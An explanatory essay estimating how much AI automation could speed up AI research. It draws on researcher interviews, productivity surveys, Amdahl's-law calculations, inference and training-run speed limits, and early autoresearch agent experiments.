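### Five researchers re-imagine their own work

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described an imaginary company in which 30 AI copies replace each employee. The copies are as able as the person they replace but think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much mental labor. Computing power for experiments keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on additional computers.

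The interviewers asked each researcher to pick a large past project that had taken at least a month and estimate how long it would have taken at this company. They then asked how quickly the company would make the progress that normally takes 3, 10 or 30 years, though some researchers answered for other periods.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' progress in 2 years, 10 in 4 or 5, 30 in 10 |
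| 2 | 2 to 10 times as fast | 5 years' progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times as fast (8 months become 3 or 4 weeks), perhaps much faster | 60 years' progress in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times as fast | 3 years' progress in 0.3 years, 10 in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' progress in 1 year, 10 in 1 or 2 |

Forethought summarises the right-hand column as a speedup of 2 to 20, although the first researcher's figure for three years' progress is 1.5.

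The answers about past projects come closest to a direct estimate of the serial share, because the researchers knew what the steps had been. Suppose the thinking on a project's critical path takes a thirtieth of its former time and the runs take as long as before. If the whole project goes S times as fast, the runs must have made up

(30/S − 1) / 29

of the original path. A tenfold speedup implies that 7 percent of the path was run time. The first researcher's 50 percent implies 66 percent, or 48 percent if "50% faster" meant half the time. The second researcher's range covers nearly everything in between.

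These shares are probably too low for the original projects. The researchers could assume that the copies would also run fewer or smaller experiments, so the projects may have involved more waiting than the formula suggests. The 30-fold increase in numbers makes little difference. Even if the copies could divide the thinking perfectly, a tenfold speedup would imply a run share of 10 percent instead of 7.

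The third researcher also saw some chance that the eight-month project would take only two to seven days, which is roughly 35 to 120 times as fast. Thinking 30 times faster would not be enough to achieve that. The copies would also have to share the thinking, and nearly all the waiting would have to disappear.

Most of the five named the run time of experiments as the main limit. One said that experiments were already waiting for computers, a slightly different problem because more computers would shorten the wait but not the runs. Another doubted that the extra copies would help in proportion to their number, because they might make work for one another, such as reviewing each other's code. The scenario increases both the number of copies and their speed, so the answers do not show how much each contributes.

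The interviewers found all five researchers through their professional networks. Forethought considers their views most representative of people who expect AI to advance fairly quickly.

### Whether better experiments would remove the wait

The interviewers also asked about several ways around the shortage of computing power. The speedups below apply only to the experimental part of a project. If experiments take up half of a project's critical path, making them twice as fast makes the whole project only 1.33 times as fast.

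| Researcher | Experiments never have bugs | Experiments are better designed | Experiments are as small as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | less than for bugs | more than for bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

Multiplying the three effects together gives a speedup in experiments of at most 1.45 times by the fifth researcher's estimates, and between 40 and 200 times by the third's. Multiplying overstates the total because some of the gains overlap, but the disagreement is far too large for overlap to explain.

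Part of it comes from what people count as a bug. An experiment can run without errors and still be useless because the researcher misunderstood the question. One of the five thought that avoiding such experiments would save a great deal. Plain coding errors matter less in large experiments, because teams usually try the code at a small scale first.

They also disagreed about how well people design and choose experiments now. One researcher thought many people were already excellent at it, that noisy results limit how good anyone can become, and that past experiments are a poor guide to future ones. If so, better choices would gain little. Another suspected that a few experiments account for most of the value, so a company that could recognise them in advance would need far fewer runs. AI systems might also read the entire literature, which no human can do.

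Faster coding should help most with small experiments, because they need little compute and the time spent writing them usually limits how many a team can run. But a small experiment is useful only if its result also holds at a large scale. One researcher gave the example of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by training two networks against each other and may work only with enough computing power. Another example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. Researchers can look for the smallest scale at which an effect appears, but that search also takes experiments.

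### How the working day divides

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories what their work involves. They described a cycle of forming a hypothesis, building an experiment and studying the result. Planning seemed to take relatively little time, although six of the eight stressed its importance. Coding and debugging took much longer, even for senior researchers with management duties.

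Owen showed the researchers two sample tasks for an AI system. The first was to replace part of a language model with a more efficient version, retrain it briefly and measure the result. The second was to find a bug in a GPU program. One researcher, who had once spent at least a month on variations of the first task, thought a system able to do that kind of task would automate 60 percent of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

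Their forecasts differed just as widely. Two expected that within five years AI agents would write and run experiments from a description in plain English. Two others expected only modest help, and one participant called a 20 to 50 percent gain in productivity extremely optimistic.

Progress has outpaced the cautious forecasts. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Anthropic still sees a large gap in choosing goals. These are a company's claims about its own product, but they roughly match what Owen's two optimists expected by 2029. Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* and reports that making AI systems better at programming and AI research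 is increasingly a top priority at the leading companies.

The Forethought answers, however, were based on full automation from the start, so faster progress in coding does not contradict them. It makes their disagreement about the remaining wait more important, because a company would still have to wait even when coding takes almost no time.

### Hours worked and days on the critical path

When the critical path consists of all of a researcher's working hours and nothing else, Amdahl's law allows a speedup of 2.5 if AI systems take over 60 percent of those hours. Usually, though, some of the researcher's hours are off the critical path and other things are on it.

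Suppose a researcher does twelve experiments, each of which takes two days to code and three days to run. If each experiment depends on the previous result, the researcher cannot write the next one until the current run ends, and the project takes 60 days. If the code does not depend on earlier results, the researcher can write each experiment while the previous one runs. The project then takes 38 days, because only the first two days of coding add to the 36 days of runs.

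| | Hours recorded | Duration now | Duration if coding took no time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each experiment needs the last result | 24 days of coding | 60 days | 36 days | 1.67 |
| The code can be written in advance | 24 days of coding | 38 days | 36 days | 1.06 |

The timesheets are identical. They list only coding, because nobody records hours for a computer's work. Anyone who mistook them for the critical path would therefore conclude that faster coding could speed up the project without limit.

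Work on a branch with slack causes the same mistake on a larger scale. In the six-step program, the team spends 17 days thinking, 7 of them on the optimizer and the data. Automating the thinking in those two steps would save 41 percent of the team's hours but would not change the final date, because both steps have slack.

A task that takes only a few hours of work can also cause a long delay. Anthropic found that once Claude was producing much more code, human review became a bottleneck. A reviewer may need only an hour to check a change, but if the change waits two days in a queue, the wait adds two days to the critical path.

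One of Owen's participants warned that estimates based on working hours could mislead, because the effect of automating a task varies so much between instances. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* has since divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. Such ratings could show which parts of the work are changing fastest. Estimating a speedup from them would also require a record of which tasks depend on which.

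### Anthropic's fourfold figure

The most widely discussed estimate of 2026 comes from Anthropic's staff. In March, the company polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model they were already using internally. It asked how much they produced with the model compared with working without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic gives a geometric mean of about four and notes that the answers varied widely.

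Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases. An early 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR supports this caution. It found that software developers overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by an average of 40 percentage points.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median estimate for speed was 3x, while three questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. METR had expected a difference, because AI encourages people to do things they would not otherwise bother with. For example, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though it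 adds little to the project.

In one of the value questions, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. In another, it asked how many months they would need to do last month's work without AI. METR expected larger answers to the first question because copies have to coordinate, but it found no clear difference. People may not be able to judge their own productivity precisely enough for a survey to distinguish the effect of having more workers from that of having faster ones.

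METR's sample was not representative, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who know the earlier findings about overestimation, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that knowing those findings made their estimates more realistic, though they may have overcorrected or may do different work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to judge 5,305 working sessions instead of asking people, and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven of its staff. Those figures cover only the tasks that people gave to a coding agent, so they leave out work the agent could not help with.

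### From a person's output to a company's progress

Even if Anthropic's staff did produce four times as much, the company would not advance four times as fast, because it has to test promising ideas at scale, which takes computing power. Anthropic estimated that the progress multiplier was below 2, and that reaching 2 would require about ten times the gains its staff reported.

In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which disputes the second estimate. Greenblatt first asks what "four times as productive" means. The strongest reading is that AI helps as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. A weaker reading is that it helps as much as having four times the staff, which is worth much less. A third is that last week's tasks would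 have taken four times as long without AI, although people would then have chosen different tasks.

Taking the strongest reading, he assumed that research on algorithms speeds up as labor speed to the power 0.55, with computing power unchanged. He also assumed that a third of AI progress comes from using more computing power for training, which faster staff do not affect. The multiplier is then

(2/3) × s^0.55 + 1/3,

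where s is the speed of the staff. He regarded exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 as fairly plausible too.

| Estimate | Progress multiplier if s = 4 | Staff speed needed for a multiplier of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| Exponent 0.55 | about 1.75 | 5.3 |
| Exponent 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Anthropic | below 2 | about 40 |

Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its figure. If Anthropic meant that staff would have to give answers of about 40 in a loosely worded poll, there may be no real disagreement. Greenblatt also doubted the fourfold figure. His own low-confidence guess was that AI increased speed by a factor of about 1.55, which in his formula makes progress only 18 percent faster.

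Kwa (2026) tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's figures for how much code its staff merge, which had risen eightfold. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and can partly replace other work, total output rises by a factor of about √8, or 2.8. Kwa's central estimate was lower, at 2.5, because AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa is a METR researcher but was giving a personal view, which some colleagues reject.

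A strict bottleneck would limit the gain to a factor of 2. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, researchers freed from coding could at most double the other work, and would then need only twice as much code. Kwa concluded from the eightfold increase that research does not need coding and other work in such fixed proportions. The argument depends on people writing code only when it helps their research, but AI code may be wordier, some of it may be barely useful, and people may write more because they enjoy it.

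Kwa's estimate also concerns how much one researcher produces, not how soon a chain of experiments ends. Someone who no longer has to write code may triple their output by running three projects at once, but each project still can't finish until its training runs do.

### A biomedical project in two speeds

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimated task by task how much AI could speed up biomedical research. They divided a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication, and classified every task except carrying out the experiments as mental work. They then collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications, using the lower ones to choose a factor of 2 for current AI and the higher ones to choose factors of 100 for mental work and 25 for physical work with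 much more advanced systems.

Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of physical work. Three of the physical months are spent on biological processes that nobody can speed up, such as cell growth.

| | Physical work as now | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental work as now | 36 months | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Mental work 2 times faster | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
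| Mental work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Making the mental work 100 times faster shortens the project only to 12.2 months, a factor of 3, because the 12 months in the laboratory remain. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only one more week. If the physical work also goes 25 times as fast, the project takes 3.6 months, and the three-month biological wait grows from 8 percent of the project to 83 percent.

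The calculation adds up the tasks as if they were done one after another, but some of the speedups it uses come from running many experiments at once. In one study, an automated chemistry system handled 16 samples at a time and completed 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person spending half a day on each. If the samples went through in full batches, each batch took about four and a half hours, so a chemist who needed one result before planning the next experiment would have gained almost nothing. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn against confusing throughput with speed, but the factor of 25 draws on results of this kind.

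Counting publication as mental work creates a similar difficulty. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study they cite, while another found that reviewers spend about six hours on each review in each round. Thinking a hundred times faster would save less than those six hours, and the rest of the 17 weeks would remain unless journals changed how they work. If 6 of the 24 months counted as mental work in the example were really spent waiting for reviewers, committees and colleagues, the fastest version of the project would take 9.5 months instead of 3.6, and the speedup would fall from 10 to 3.8.

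Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects took 72 months on average, and mental tasks took up 73 percent of that time, close to the two-thirds in the example. Seven of the eight thought the highest speedups were too large for forming hypotheses and for carrying out experiments, and all seven who answered about designing experiments thought the same. They found large speedups more believable for ethics approval and writing papers. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a definite time.

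DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that such limits will matter more as reasoning becomes less scarce, because reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. Machine learning researchers make most of their measurements on computers, and they can often redesign the process to finish sooner. This gives them an advantage over a biologist waiting for cells to grow.

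## How fast models can think and how short a training run can be

Forecasts of very fast AI research usually assume that AIs doing research will think 30 or 50 times as fast as people. Engineers can check this assumption by measuring how quickly a language model produces text and calculating what slows it down. They can make a similar calculation for the training run, which is the other half of the critical path.

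### Why a model writes one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a piece of reasoning 10,000 tokens long normally takes 10,000 passes through the model, one after another. Reading is faster because all the tokens of a document exist from the start, so the chips can process them together.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates how long each pass takes. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so even if the whole model fitted on one chip, one pass would take 42 milliseconds, or 24 tokens per second.

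Several chips can each read part of the model at the same time, but they have to combine their results before the next part of the calculation can begin. Erdil assumes four such exchanges in each of the model's 80 layers. An exchange takes longer when more chips take part, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number. In a simple version of the calculation, n chips need

42.4/n + 0.64 × (√n − 1)

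milliseconds per token.

| Chips | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24 |
| 8 | 155 |
| 26 | 235 |
| 100 | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, adding more makes the model slower. For the same reason, faster memory increases speed less than proportionally. Groq's chips read memory up to 24 times as fast as an H100, but the fastest service on them is only two or three times as fast. Larger models are also slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that quadrupling the number of parameters halves the speed.

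Speculative decoding avoids some of the waiting. A small, fast model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. This applies the method of running expected continuations in advance to text. If the large model accepts 80 percent of the proposed tokens, one pass yields at most five tokens on average. Erdil calculates that, after allowing for the small model's running time, the technique doubles the speed of a 405-billion-parameter Llama model at a similar cost per token.

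### Speed costs copies

Fetching the parameters takes far longer than the arithmetic for a single token. Once a chip has fetched them, it can use them for many requests, and an H100 can serve about 300 at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Companies therefore group requests. Large groups produce the most text per chip, but the chips must exchange more data, which slows every request in the group.

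In Erdil's figures for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, an economical arrangement uses 8 chips to serve 58 requests at 61 tokens per second each, while the fastest uses 48 chips to serve a single request at 122 tokens per second. An owner of 48 chips could therefore run 348 copies of the model at 61 tokens per second, or one copy at twice that speed.

Hardly anyone would pay for that last bit of speed, but moderate increases cost much less. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers the same Claude models at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed. At its launch for Claude Opus 4.6, it cost up to six times the standard price per token, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. If the price reflected the hardware used, a fast copy would need up to 15 times as much hardware as an ordinary one, because it produces 2.5 times as many tokens at six times the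 price per token.

Prices are only a rough guide because they also depend on what customers will pay. The premium for speed seems to be shrinking. A million output tokens from the fast version of Opus 4.6 cost at least $150, while Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* lists the newer model at $50. OpenAI charges twice the standard rate for fast service on GPT-5.6 Sol. At twice the standard price per token, a copy running 2.5 times as fast would cost as much as five ordinary copies.

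Whether it is better to buy one faster copy or several ordinary ones can depend on the size of the premium. With a parallelization exponent of 0.4, 15 ordinary copies are worth 3.0 times as much as one, compared with 2.5 times for the faster copy. If the same money buys only five ordinary copies, they are worth 1.9 times as much as one, and the faster copy is better.

Research may cost more than these figures suggest, because it requires keeping a lot of material in context. For each new token, the chips also read stored data about every earlier token in the conversation, and they must do this separately for each request. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, a conversation of 100,000 tokens adds 36 gigabytes of data to read per request. With more than about seven such requests at once, the chips spend more time reading this data than reading the model itself. Newer designs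 reduce the amount of data, and Erdil finds that DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token.

### From tokens to working speed

In February 2026, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gave the ordinary speed of Claude Opus 4.6 as 68.2 tokens per second, which fast mode would raise to about 170. The same month, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a coding model that produces more than 1,000 tokens per second on specialized chips made by Cerebras. Codex-Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so the chips account for only part of its speed. Cerebras said it expected to offer such speeds for the largest frontier models during 2026.

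If a researcher thinks at about the pace of speech, 150 words (200 tokens) a minute, and the model needs as many tokens as the researcher to solve the same problem, ordinary service is about 20 times as fast as the researcher. But models often write out long detours and check their work repeatedly, so the table also shows the result if they need five times as many tokens.

| Service | Tokens per second | Thinking speed with equal numbers of tokens | Thinking speed if the model needs five times as many |
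|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 20 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 170 | 51 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,000 | 300 | 60 |

The 30-fold speed in *AI 2027* would require 100 tokens per second on the first assumption and 500 on the second. Greenblatt's 50-fold speed would require 167 and 833, respectively. These speeds are technically plausible, but for the largest models they may require specialized chips or running many fewer copies of the model.

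Other assumptions would change the result considerably. Someone who writes 2,000 words of finished text in an eight-hour day produces about 2,700 tokens, which Opus 4.6 could write in 40 seconds. That makes the model more than 700 times as fast, not counting any thinking it does before it writes. AI systems can also work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, which multiplies the work done per calendar week by another 4.2. But none of these figures includes the time an AI researcher spends waiting for a program to compile or a test to finish, which counts as run time even when it happens during coding.

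### From minutes to months

A training run consists of updates to the model's parameters that have to happen in sequence, so

duration = number of sequential updates × time per update.

A run of 100,000 updates that take 3 seconds each lasts 300,000 seconds, or about 3.5 days.

The length of real training runs varies widely with model size. The next table uses the common rule of training on about 20 tokens per parameter. It assumes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token and H100 chips running at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

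| Parameters | Training tokens | H100 chips | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 8 | 6 minutes |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 8 | 10 hours |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 512 | 16 hours |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 50,000 | 10 weeks |

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that training a leading model took about three months as of March 2025, which is close to the figure in the last row. A model with ten times as many parameters needs a hundred times as much computation, because it also trains on ten times as much text. A researcher working with the smallest model could see dozens of results in a day, one after another, while one whose question requires a frontier model would see about five in a year.

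### Why more chips stop helping

Chips can share the work of an update by each processing part of the batch of text, doing part of each layer's arithmetic, or handling a different group of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled all of these together. As the work is split into smaller pieces, the chips spend more of their time moving data. When the amount of data they must move limits their speed, ten times as many chips still make the run roughly five times as fast. Once the delay in starting each operation or sending each message takes up all the time, adding chips can't make the run any faster, because it doesn't shorten that delay.

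A laboratory can also use larger batches, so that the model needs fewer updates. A batch gives an estimate of how the parameters should change, and a larger batch makes the estimate more accurate. Past a certain size, known as the critical batch size, further accuracy hardly matters. By a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier work, the number of updates is proportional to

1 + B/b,

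where b is the batch size and B the critical batch size. Suppose a run already uses batches of the critical size. If the laboratory then makes both its batches and its supply of chips n times as large, and each update takes as long as before, the run goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/n)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of one half. Ten times as many chips give a speedup of 1.8, and no number of them can more than halve the duration. In practice the critical size grows as the model improves, so batches can be larger later in the run.

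Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also estimated the shortest possible update. Each operation and its message take at least 9 millionths of a second, and a model with 100 blocks of layers must perform 400 of them in sequence, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At that rate, the run of 100,000 updates would last six minutes instead of 3.5 days.

They found that in a three-month training run, chips start to lose much of their efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, and that a run of more than about 2 × 10³¹ operations is impossible in that time. Their formulas also give the shortest possible duration for a run of a given size, and this duration grows with the square root of the number of operations.

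| Training computation (operations) | Shortest duration at good efficiency | Absolute minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2 days | 1.5 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 6 days | 5 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 20 days | 15 hours |
| 10²⁸ | 64 days | 2 days |

The original estimates of computation could be off by a factor of 10 to 100, which would change these durations by a factor of 3 to 10. The durations also depend on how quickly batches can grow with the size of the run. Under the paper's most optimistic assumption, the limit on efficient three-month runs would rise about 100,000-fold.

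When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote, the largest training run had used about 10²⁶ operations. By their figures, it could have finished in a week with about 180,000 H100 chips running at full speed. So runs of that size take months mainly because chips are scarce and companies prefer to train the largest model they can. Forethought similarly describes run length as a compromise between finishing early and the price of computing power. If models went out of date within weeks, companies would probably choose shorter runs.

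### Shorter experiments

The most obvious way to save time is to test an idea on a smaller model and extrapolate. Forethought cites GPT-4, some of whose properties OpenAI predicted from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. On the same chips, a thousandth of the computation would take two hours instead of three months, if the chips stayed equally busy. But training a small model involves less work to divide among the chips. By the square-root rule, the shortest possible duration falls only by a factor of about 32, so small experiments save more computing power than waiting time when chips are plentiful.

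Researchers can also stop a run as soon as they have their answer. If nine ideas in ten fail, and each failure is clear after a tenth of the run, stopping them then cuts the average run to 19 percent of its full length. The successful run still has to finish, and some problems appear only late in training. AI systems doing the research could watch every run continuously, which people seldom have time to do.

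Other improvements don't require a new model. Forethought mentions better prompts, software that lets a model use tools, and short further training. Some of these raised performance in particular domains as much as using five times the training computation would have, and a few as much as using about 100 times. A team can test such changes on an existing model within hours or days. Changes to a model's basic design or early training are harder to test this way because both are already fixed in an existing model.

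Finally, a laboratory can use gains in algorithmic efficiency to shorten training runs. In Forethought's example, algorithms become 30 times as efficient and runs initially last two months. The laboratory could cut the runs to a third of that length and still train its models with ten times as much effective computation.

### Improvements that appear only at scale

Small experiments are misleading if the best ideas look ordinary in small models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the benefit of some improvements grows with the amount of training computation, so a laboratory may have to commit a great deal of computing power before it can recognise them.

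In an invented example, a team compares two methods by how much computation they save.

| Training computation (operations) | Saving from method A | Saving from method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 10²¹ | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 10²⁴ | 1.3 times | 4.4 times |

A team that tested both only at the smallest scale would choose A. If it also tested them with 30 times as much computation, it would see B's advantage rise to about 1.55 and might guess the trend. It could run all four experiments in one round. Extrapolation fails when a method has no effect until the model reaches a certain size, as some researchers suspected was true of learning from human feedback.

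The evidence about how much progress is of this kind is mixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested statistical models in which algorithms could become more valuable at larger scales, and concluded that the effect was negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sides with Gundlach and colleagues, calling their evidence against uniform progress conclusive. It illustrates the consequences with an extreme case:

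capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training computation. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do nothing until the laboratory gets more computing power, however fast its researchers think.

But the same paper offers another explanation for the finding. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scales because they expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for and find different methods. Forethought raises the opposite possibility, that each increase in computing power made new easy discoveries available, and that these would run out sooner if computing power stopped growing. Past progress makes it hard to tell which is right, because computing power was growing throughout.

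### Training every generation again

Researchers may have to train a new model from scratch to benefit from improvements they find in small experiments. Forethought's note on retraining examines whether this would prevent AI progress from accelerating. It uses a rough estimate that software must double in efficiency five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, including retraining, the laboratory must also halve its training time, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. Needing six doublings instead of five makes the acceleration about 20 percent slower. The slowdown is largest in the fastest scenarios. In a very aggressive one, where a single doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two.

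The note assumes that half the computation takes half the time. This is reasonable while chips are the constraint, but not for a run already as short as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits allow. By the square-root rule, halving the duration of such a run requires cutting its computation to a quarter, which takes two doublings of efficiency. The total would then be seven, or 40 percent more than without retraining.

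Forethought also ran a simple simulation. It starts with a system that can automate AI research after a 100-day training run, at a time when software already improves about ten times as fast as in 2025. The laboratory then divides its training computers between finding better algorithms and continuing to train the system. The table gives the time until capabilities become infinite in the model.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining (months) | With retraining, first run 100 days (months) | With retraining, first run 30 days (months) |
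|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long in the simulation, compared with 20 percent longer in the first analysis. The effect is larger in the simulation because AI suddenly takes over research while training runs still last for months. In the first analysis, laboratories shorten runs gradually as progress speeds up, so runs are already short when the explosion begins.

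Forethought describes the work as rough. The first analysis overstates the delay from training because it assumes research stops during a run, when in practice researchers would keep working. The simulation treats training as continuous, with each day's computation improving the system immediately, so it understates the delay by leaving out the wait for a new model to finish. Both support the conclusion that retraining would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, as long as runs can keep getting shorter.

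### What faster thinking is worth

The following table applies the chain-time formula to three possible chains, first with runs of their present length and then with runs one-fifth as long.

| Share of the chain spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 50 times faster | 10 times faster, runs 5 times shorter | 50 times faster, runs 5 times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.24 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
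| 50% | 1.82 | 1.96 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 4.63 | 8.3 | 17.9 |

If thinking takes up 20 percent of the chain, going from 10 to 50 times human speed saves only 2 percent of the remaining time. Because a laboratory would have to run many fewer copies to get that extra speed, it would do better to keep the copies and use them to shorten the experiments. If thinking takes up 80 percent, the same increase saves 23 percent of the remaining time, and more than half once the runs are a fifth as long.

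## Experiments that give AI research agents more workers or more time

The shares of thinking in that table are assumptions. An experimenter could measure the effect of extra workers directly by giving the same research problem to one researcher and to a group, and timing both. People are poor subjects for this because no two are alike and nobody can repeat a problem without remembering the first attempt. The experiment is much easier with AI *agents*, language models that write and run code by themselves, because an experimenter can start a hundred identical agents from the same point. In 2026 several groups tried something close to this.

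### Inferring a serial fraction from a speedup

Amdahl's law goes from a serial fraction to a speedup. In 1990 Alan Karp and Horace Flatt proposed the reverse calculation in *Measuring parallel processor performance*. If P workers finish a job S times as fast as one worker, the serial fraction is

e = (1/S − 1/P) / (1 − 1/P).

If 16 workers reach a target 9 times as fast as one worker, the serial fraction e is (0.111 − 0.0625)/0.9375, or about 5 percent. By Amdahl's law, the speedup could then never exceed about 19, however many workers were added. If the 16 workers were only 4 times as fast, e would be 20 percent and the limit would be 5.

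The calculation needs only two durations, not a dependency graph. But e then includes everything that holds the workers back, such as machine start-up time, as well as the serial steps. According to lecture slides from HPI, a German computing institute, if e grows with the number of workers, the cause is overhead. In research, e can also grow because the workers run out of things to do. In the six-step program from the first section, which has no overhead, e is 58 percent with three workers and 69 percent with ten. A value of e measured with 16 workers is therefore a poor guide to what 16,000 could achieve.

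S must be calculated from the times taken to reach the same result. Experiments per hour are easier to count, but the count doesn't distinguish useful work from useless work. In the two searches among a million possibilities, 999 searchers did 999 times as many tests per day as one, so using tests per day to calculate S would make e zero in both. But they reached the answer 10 times as fast when finding the faulty change and 1.01 times as fast when following the trail, which makes e 10 percent and 99 percent.

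### One agent, one GPU, five minutes

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, which many later experiments use. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, such as an H100, and tests it on unseen text. If the model has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards it and tries another. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.

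Five-minute runs allow at most 12 experiments an hour. According to SkyPilot, an open-source project for running jobs on cloud computers, the agent also spends about 30 seconds editing the code and 30 seconds reading the result, so it completes about ten. In Karpathy's first overnight run, the agent found about 20 improvements that together cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11 percent. Karpathy had tuned the same code by hand for months, but The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that the agent found adjustments he had overlooked, some of which affect one another.

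Training takes up 83 percent of this cycle, so an infinitely fast agent would make the cycle only 1.2 times as fast. The larger gain came from replacing the human. If a person needed half an hour for what the agent does in a minute, the cycle would take 35 minutes instead of 6, which would make the agent's cycle 5.8 times as fast as the person's.

Other agents spend their time similarly. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), experiments took 67 to 83 percent of the time three agents needed to produce research papers. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a program that one agent ran over several weeks. About 90 percent of that time went to training or waiting in a queue for computers. If nothing else changed, infinitely fast thinking would speed up the three agents by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 and the several-week program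 by 1.1. More computers could shorten the queue, but not the training.

### Sixteen GPUs instead of one

SkyPilot gave a single agent 16 GPUs. In about eight hours, the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results, and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974. SkyPilot says a sequential search would have taken 72 hours, nine times as long. For that speedup on 16 GPUs, the Karp–Flatt formula gives a serial fraction e of about 5 percent, the same as in the earlier example.

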